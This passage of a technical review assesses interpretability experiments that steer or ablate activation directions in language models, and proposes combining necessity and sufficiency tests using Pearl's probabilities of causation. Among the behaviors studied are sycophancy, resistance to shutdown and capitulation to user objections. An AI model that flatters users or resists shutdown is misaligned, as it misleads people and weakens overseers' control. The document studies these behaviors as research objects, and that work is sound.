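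Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But replacing a vector with a random one of equal length also changes the activation more, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The Qwen results are close to this, so they are little evidence that the perpendicular directions had unusually weak effects.

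Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space by finding the directions along which activations vary appreciably over 200 prompts, about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and treating all the others as having no effect on the output. But activations don't vary along dormant directions either, and changing the activation along one can have a large effect. Also, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that their estimate matches the null space in the proof.

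So the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that trait scores can't identify a unique steering vector, not the paper's claim of equivalence. Braun similarly found that vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. If several vectors produce the same behavior, one vector's success is not evidence that later layers read that particular vector.

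### Controls for activation addition

Controls can show whether an effect depends on the direction or whether any disturbance of similar size would produce it. Raj tested contrastive activation addition, which computes a difference in means from pairs of opposite answers to the same question. The tests covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and resistance to shutdown.

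Raj chose layers and strengths on validation data, with limits on how much performance the models could lose on three general benchmarks. This produced 109 distinct settings, some of which increased a behavior and some of which reduced it. On new questions with two possible answers, Raj measured how far the probability of the behavior-matching answer moved in the intended direction. Each setting had three sets of 20 controls:

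- *Matched norm:* random directions with the same length as the real one.
- *Shuffled labels:* directions that Raj computed from the same pairs of answers after swapping the two answers in each pair with probability one half.
- *Matched off-target disruption:* random directions, scaled so that they changed next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors as much as the real direction did, to within 10%.

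The real directions had an average gain of 0.124, or 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.144. Averaged over the 109 settings, the gains for all three controls were close to zero:

| Control in Raj | Average gain | Settings where the real direction exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Matched norm | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
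| Matched off-target disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The average gains make the controls look weaker than they are. A random direction is as likely to reduce a behavior as to increase it, so a set of controls can average zero even if each has a substantial effect. The last column is more informative because it compares the real direction with the 97.5th percentile of the control gains, which, with 20 controls, lies between the highest and second-highest gains. In Llama 3.1, the real direction exceeded this percentile of the shuffled-label controls in only 17 of 32 settings.

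*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) helps explain why shuffled labels are a tougher comparison than random directions. In 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B, random directions were nearly perpendicular to the real one, while directions from shuffled labels often remained substantially aligned with it. If every pair had the same difference $d$, randomly swapping labels within pairs and averaging the differences would give a multiple of $d$. Rescaling this to the original length would give either $d$ or $-d$, unless the swaps cancelled exactly. A shuffled direction can therefore steer as well as the real one, so failing to beat every shuffled direction doesn't show that the real direction is nonspecific.

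Two vectors of equal length may disturb the model by very different amounts if later layers are more sensitive to one of them. To address this, Raj looked for a strength at which each control disrupted the model on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. Raj found one for 94.7% of these controls, and the real directions still had a much larger effect. General disruption therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

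These controls show that the effect is specific to the direction, but a dormant direction could pass them too. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along any particular dormant direction. Directions from shuffled labels also mostly miss the dormant direction, because activations have the same value along it for both answers. Raj says that specificity doesn't make a direction the model's unique representation of a behavior.

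A confounded direction could also pass the shuffled-label test. Suppose the refusing answers in the pairs are more formal than the compliant ones. The real direction then represents formality as well as refusal, and shuffling the labels weakens both. Even if the real direction has a larger effect than the shuffled ones, the test doesn't show whether formality or refusal changed the answers.

Nor does a specific effect on two-choice questions guarantee the same effect in ordinary replies. Raj had another model score free-form replies from 0 to 4 for each of three behaviors:

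| Behavior | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. Raj tested only 24 prompts per behavior in each model and didn't check the scores against human ratings, but the success on two-choice questions didn't fully carry over for refusal and hallucination.

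## How should the two tests be combined?

Researchers learn most from the two tests when they run both on the same items and count how many pass both. The tests' separate success rates don't determine that number. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that help show why.

### Pearl's three probabilities

Pearl (1999) argued in *Probabilities of causation* that necessity and sufficiency are independent aspects of causation, and that explaining a particular event requires both. He began with the legal question of whether a defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage.

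Let $x$ mean that a possible cause is present and $x'$ that it is absent, and let $y$ and $y'$ mean the same for the effect. A subscript marks what an experimenter sets, so $y_x$ means that the effect occurs when the experimenter makes the cause present. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write the probability of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of necessity and sufficiency together (PNS) as

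$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

Among the prompts where a refusal direction is active and the model refuses, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share on which the model would have complied without the direction. Among the prompts where the direction is inactive and the model complies, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share on which activating the direction would have caused a refusal. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts on which the model would refuse with the direction active and comply with it inactive.

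The three are related by

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(x,y)\,\mathrm{PN} + P(x',y')\,\mathrm{PS}$$

If half of the prompts belong to each group, a PN of 0.8 and a PS of 0.6 give a PNS of 0.7.

A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so medical data usually give only a range for these probabilities. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the narrowest possible ranges and found that they shrink to a single value under some added assumptions. Suppose a behavior occurs on 90% of prompts when a researcher sets a direction high and on 20% when it is set low. PNS must then be between 70% and 80%. It is 70% if no prompts show the behavior only when the direction is low, and 80% if 10% of prompts do.

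With a language model, the researcher can count these prompts directly by running each prompt twice under different interventions. If the model always picks its most probable next token, any difference between the two replies comes from the interventions. But the counts measure the effects of those particular interventions, including any side effects.

### What counts as present?

Pearl's cause is either present or absent, but the component along a direction can take any value. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) notes that fixing an input at one value can't represent how a model typically behaves over a range of values. Fixing a direction's component at one value has the same limitation. If the component is usually between 5 and 7 on prompts with the behavior and between 1 and 3 on prompts without it, a researcher can draw replacement values from these two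 ranges and average the results.

Both tests should use the same two ranges of values for the component. If a researcher ablates the component to 0 in one test and raises it to 22 in the other, the tests compare different pairs of conditions, and the formula for PNS no longer applies.

Sampling creates another problem. When the model picks its next token at random according to the probabilities, the same prompt can give different replies without any intervention. Watson and Beckers study causes whose effects remain random in this way. Let $b$ be the probability of the behavior on one prompt with the direction high, and $c$ the probability with it low. If the two replies are independent given the prompt, the probability of necessity and sufficiency for that prompt is

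$$b\,(1-c)$$

Suppose $b$ and $c$ are both 0.7, so the direction has no effect. The formula still gives $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. In a necessity test on this prompt, 30% of refusals would seem to disappear after ablation, but just as many would disappear if the researcher resampled from the unmodified model. A researcher who samples replies therefore needs to include this resampling as a control, or estimate $b - c$ from many replies per prompt.

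### Why separate rates aren't enough

A researcher can run both tests on each item by making it a matched pair of prompts, one that elicits the behavior and one that doesn't. The necessity test uses the first prompt, and the sufficiency test uses the second.

Suppose 70 of 100 pairs pass the necessity test and 70 pass the sufficiency test. If the same 30 pairs fail both, then 70 pass both. If the failures don't overlap at all, 60 pairs fail one test or the other and only 40 pass both. In general, with a necessity rate $N$ and a sufficiency rate $S$, the joint rate $J$ satisfies

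$$\max(0,\, N + S - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(N, S)$$

If items pass each test at a rate of 70% but pass both at a joint rate of only 40%, this would suggest that the model uses the direction differently on different items. That difference can't be seen from the two separate rates. A joint rate can't be calculated if the tests use unrelated sets of prompts.

Averaging graded effects hides the same information. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They measured the gap $G$, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the other one. Necessity was the share of this gap that disappeared when they replaced a group of neurons' activations with their averages. Sufficiency was how far the gap moved towards its value on the opposite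 sentence when they copied the neurons' activations from that sentence. They looked for the smallest group that scored at least 50% on both.

This is a stricter requirement than passing either test alone, but both scores are averages over sentences, so half of the sentences could account for most of the necessity and the other half for most of the sufficiency. The two scores also have different scales. Suppose $G$ is 3 on one sentence and $-3$ on its partner. At 50% necessity, $G$ falls from 3 to 1.5, and the model still gives the correct verb a higher probability. At 50% sufficiency, $G$ falls to 0, and the model gives both verbs the same probability.

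### Joint rates in vision-language models

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, counted the individual items that passed both tests. They showed 50 national flags to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked for each country's capital. They kept the items that a model answered correctly with the flag but incorrectly with a plain grey image.

Huang and Wang represented a concept by a set of directions, each associated with one word in the model's vocabulary. A small change to the model's state along a word's direction raises that word's score more, on average, than the same-sized change in any other direction. To represent a flag, they used a search to pick up to 35 of these directions that together best reproduced the difference between the model's state for that flag and its average state for other flags.

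If $P$ picks out the part of a state that lies in the space spanned by these directions, the two interventions are

$$h'_{\text{flag}} = (I-P)\,h_{\text{flag}} + P\,h_{\text{grey}}, \qquad h'_{\text{grey}} = (I-P)\,h_{\text{grey}} + P\,h_{\text{flag}}$$

An item passes the necessity test if the first intervention makes the answer wrong, and it passes the sufficiency test if the second makes the answer correct. Huang and Wang applied both at all layers that process text.

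In Qwen3-VL-8B, the results depended on which concept was replaced. Sets of 15 or more directions for the capital itself restored nearly every correct answer, and most items that passed the necessity test also passed the sufficiency test. But the capital is the answer to the question, and the intervention included the last layers, so restoring these directions may do little more than write the answer into the output.

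Directions for the country are a better test, because the model still has to get from the country to its capital. The intervention restored about 85% of the answers with up to 35 of these directions, but only 15% of items passed both tests. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answers. Information about the country could also remain outside these directions. The sufficiency rate is high partly because the search selected directions that reproduce much of what distinguishes one flag's state from the others.

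The joint rate here is much lower than Pearl's PNS would be. By the inequality above, a sufficiency rate of 85% and a joint rate of 15% mean that the necessity rate is between 15% and 30%. If each flag run and each grey run counts as a separate case, PNS is the average of the necessity and sufficiency rates, so it is between 50% and 57.5%. PNS counts a case if changing the direction changes the answer with everything else fixed. The joint rate requires this both when the rest of the state comes from the flag and when it comes from the grey image. Researchers who report "necessary and sufficient" rates should therefore specify whether they mean PNS or the joint rate.

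Huang and Wang repeated the test with up to 25 country directions in nine models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In all three families, the necessity rate fell as the models got larger. The sufficiency rate rose with size in DeepSeek and Gemma but fell in Qwen. The joint rate was below the sufficiency rate in every model. The necessity rate may fall because larger models have more alternative routes to the answer, but 25 directions also cover a smaller share of a larger model's state, which could lower the rate without any change in redundancy.

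### Both tests on clarifying questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* ran both tests on derailing, where the model asks a clarifying question instead of answering. The prompts were 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate tone or emphasis, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B derailed on 42 of them. A panel of models judged each reply.

The direction was the difference in means between derailed and other items at layer 40, taken at the last token before the reply. The study computed it from 50 items and tested it on the other 50 by adding $\alpha v$ at layer 40, where $v$ has length 1:

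| Strength $\alpha$ | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The paper's abstract gives the effect as 0% to 86%, comparing the two ends of this range. Compared with no intervention, addition raised the rate from 40% to 86%. Only the 30 items that hadn't derailed without intervention can show sufficiency. The reported p-value at $\alpha = 12$ matches 23 items changing towards derailing and none changing away from it, so addition induced derailing on 23 of these 30 items (77%).

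These strengths may be far outside the natural range. The median length of the residual stream at layer 40 was 12.1, so the largest addition was about as long as the whole activation. The study scales $\alpha$ by this length instead of by the average difference between derailed and other items, so it's unclear which strength is closest to natural. At $\alpha = 6$, there were only 10 more derailed replies than without the intervention.

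For the necessity test, the study ablated the direction at all 80 layers. It then swapped the two halves of the data, computed a new direction, and repeated the experiment.

| Test half | Derailed before | Stopped derailing | Started derailing | Derailed after | Derailed after ablating a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 23 |

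Ablation stopped the derailment in 32 of the 44 derailed replies, or 73%. With so few items, both this rate and the 77% for sufficiency are uncertain by about 15 percentage points. In the first half, the number of derailed replies fell from 21 to 9, which slightly understates the necessity rate because two other items started to derail.

In the first half, the direction determined the outcome on about 37 of 50 items, 14 where ablation stopped the derailment and 23 where addition started it. This gives a rough probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 74% for these particular interventions. It isn't a joint rate, because the necessity test applies only to items that derail and the sufficiency test only to items that don't. A joint rate would require matched prompts, such as each ambiguous request paired with a version that supplies the missing detail.

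The study usefully checked that the two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82, and that replies stayed fluent at both extremes of the sweep. The random direction in the ablation test was a weaker control, because ablating it may have removed much less of the activation than ablating the real one. The study reports no random direction for the addition test, where the disturbance was largest, and no refit check after ablation.

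The name "derail direction" may also be too specific. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B distinguished the two kinds of item with a peak accuracy of 0.87, but a probe on a model with about a billion parameters, which hadn't written any of the replies, still reached 0.72. The study attributes this to the derailed items being more ambiguous as prompts. The direction might therefore represent ambiguity, which normally leads the model to ask a question, just as a refusal direction might represent harm.

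### Ablation without addition

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied what makes a model give up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and then replied with objections such as "Are you certain about that?" For each model, they compared activations from replies that switched to a wrong answer with those from replies that kept the correct answer to the same questions.

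Before collecting data, they set a standard for usable directions. A direction had to separate the two kinds of reply on held-out questions with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.70, and do better than directions from shuffled labels. No model below 7 billion parameters met this standard, and the three larger ones did. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models:

| Model | ROC-AUC | Reversals before ablation | Change after ablation, in percentage points | 95% interval |
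|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Ablating the direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals in Qwen2.5-7B, so the direction has some influence, but most of the behavior doesn't depend on it. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction separates the replies predicts whether removing it matters. Three models provide little evidence for this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, and the difference between the two Qwen results is about as large as its standard error. The Llama result excludes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama belongs to a different model family.

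The smaller Qwen model also served as the negative control. Ablating a poor direction in one model doesn't show what ablating an arbitrary direction would do in another. Showing that the 4.8-point drop is specific to the capitulation direction would require ablating comparable directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself.

Aamir and Bin Adil didn't test addition but propose it as future work. They say that if removing a direction reduces capitulation, adding it should increase capitulation. This isn't necessarily true, because a behavior can depend on a direction that isn't sufficient to produce it. If addition succeeded at natural strength, it would show that the direction can also make the model reverse answers it normally keeps.

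### A protocol for both tests

These studies and the problems in earlier sections suggest doing the work in the following order.

1. *Fix the behavior and the prompts.* The researcher should define the behavior before seeing results, because the definition can reverse a conclusion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found that plain objections caused more wrong answers than emotional ones did. The comparison pointed the other way, though less clearly, when they also counted replies that committed to no answer. Matched pairs make a joint rate possible, but the two prompts should differ only in what matters. Aamir and Bin Adil's pairs always differed in the type of objection too, so their direction may partly represent its wording.

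2. *Fit the direction on separate data.* The researcher should choose the direction, layer and strength without using the test items. Exchanging the two halves of the data, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did, also shows whether a different sample gives a similar direction.

3. *Add the direction within its natural range.* The first strength to try is the average difference between prompts with and without the behavior. Smaller and larger strengths then show whether the effect grows steadily. The researcher should report each rate against the unmodified model and count only items that didn't already show the behavior.

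4. *Ablate the direction wherever the model can write it again.* This usually means every layer and token position. The replacement value should be typical of prompts without the behavior. Running the ablation at the layer used for addition as well makes the two tests easier to compare.

5. *Refit a probe.* If a new probe can still read the concept after ablation, the researcher has to erase the remaining copies before drawing conclusions about the concept.

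6. *Run controls for each intervention.* Ablation needs comparison directions that change the activations by a similar amount, and addition needs random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels. A positive control checks that the method can find a direction at all. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to distinguish conversations with and without an objection, and it succeeded perfectly in all eight models.

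7. *Ablate jointly.* If the behavior survives, the researcher should remove the direction together with likely backups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did something similar with sparse-autoencoder features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing as many additional random features had almost no further effect on the answer. That is evidence against widely spread redundancy, but a random set could easily miss one specific backup.

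8. *Check coherence in every run.* This includes the unmodified model, because the software used for interventions can itself cause problems. In Aamir and Bin Adil's Llama test, 13% of replies fell into repetition both with and without ablation, compared with under 1% in their usual software. They also found that lower numerical precision changed about one judgment in ten, so both conditions need the same precision.

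The researcher can then sort the matched pairs into four groups: those that pass both tests, only the necessity test, only the sufficiency test, or neither. The group sizes give the pass rate for each test and for both together, and the groups show which pairs to examine next.

### What each outcome supports

The claims below apply when the replies are coherent and the controls have much weaker effects. "The behavior" means the behavior on the tested prompts.

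| Outcome | Strongest warranted claim | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Most items pass both tests at natural strength | The behavior depends on this direction, and supplying the direction can produce it. | Use prompts where possible meanings come apart, such as harm and refusal, to find out what the direction represents. |
| Both rates are high but the joint rate is low | The direction is necessary on some items and sufficient on others. | Compare the groups of items, then repeat the tests on new prompts of each kind. |
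| Most items pass only the necessity test | The behavior depends on this direction, but supplying it at natural strength is not enough. | Add it to prompts that already have the other likely conditions, and ablate it during unrelated tasks to look for a more general role. |
| Most items pass only the sufficiency test | The direction can produce the behavior, but the behavior doesn't depend on it. | Refit a probe to look for surviving copies, then ablate jointly to look for backups. |
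| Addition works only far above natural strength | A strong intervention along the direction can induce the behavior. | Look for a missing partner signal, and compare how later layers respond to strong additions and to ordinary prompts. |
| Most items pass neither test | These interventions had no effect larger than the confidence interval allows. | Try other layers and positions, and check that the method works on a known direction. |

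A claim about a partial effect should state the size of the effect. For example, the evidence supports saying that ablating the capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-7B lowered reversals from 17.8% to 13.0% on held-out trivia questions, and that sufficiency remains untested. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude only that the direction is causally involved in capitulation in this model, and they say they haven't located the mechanism.

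Ablating the direction stopped 32 of the 44 derailed replies, and a very large addition caused derailment in 23 of 30 items that had not derailed. The next experiments should repeat the addition at natural strength, with random vectors for comparison, and test the direction on ambiguous requests whose tone is unobjectionable. If ablation also stops the model from asking clarifying questions about those requests, the direction probably represents ambiguity more than a conflict with the model's values.

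Huang and Wang's country directions mostly fit the sufficiency-only row. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the directions can usually restore the name of the capital when the image is grey, but the model seldom depends on them when the image shows the flag. Training a new probe for the country after the necessity intervention would help show whether the model still has that information in another form or produces the capital's name in a different way.
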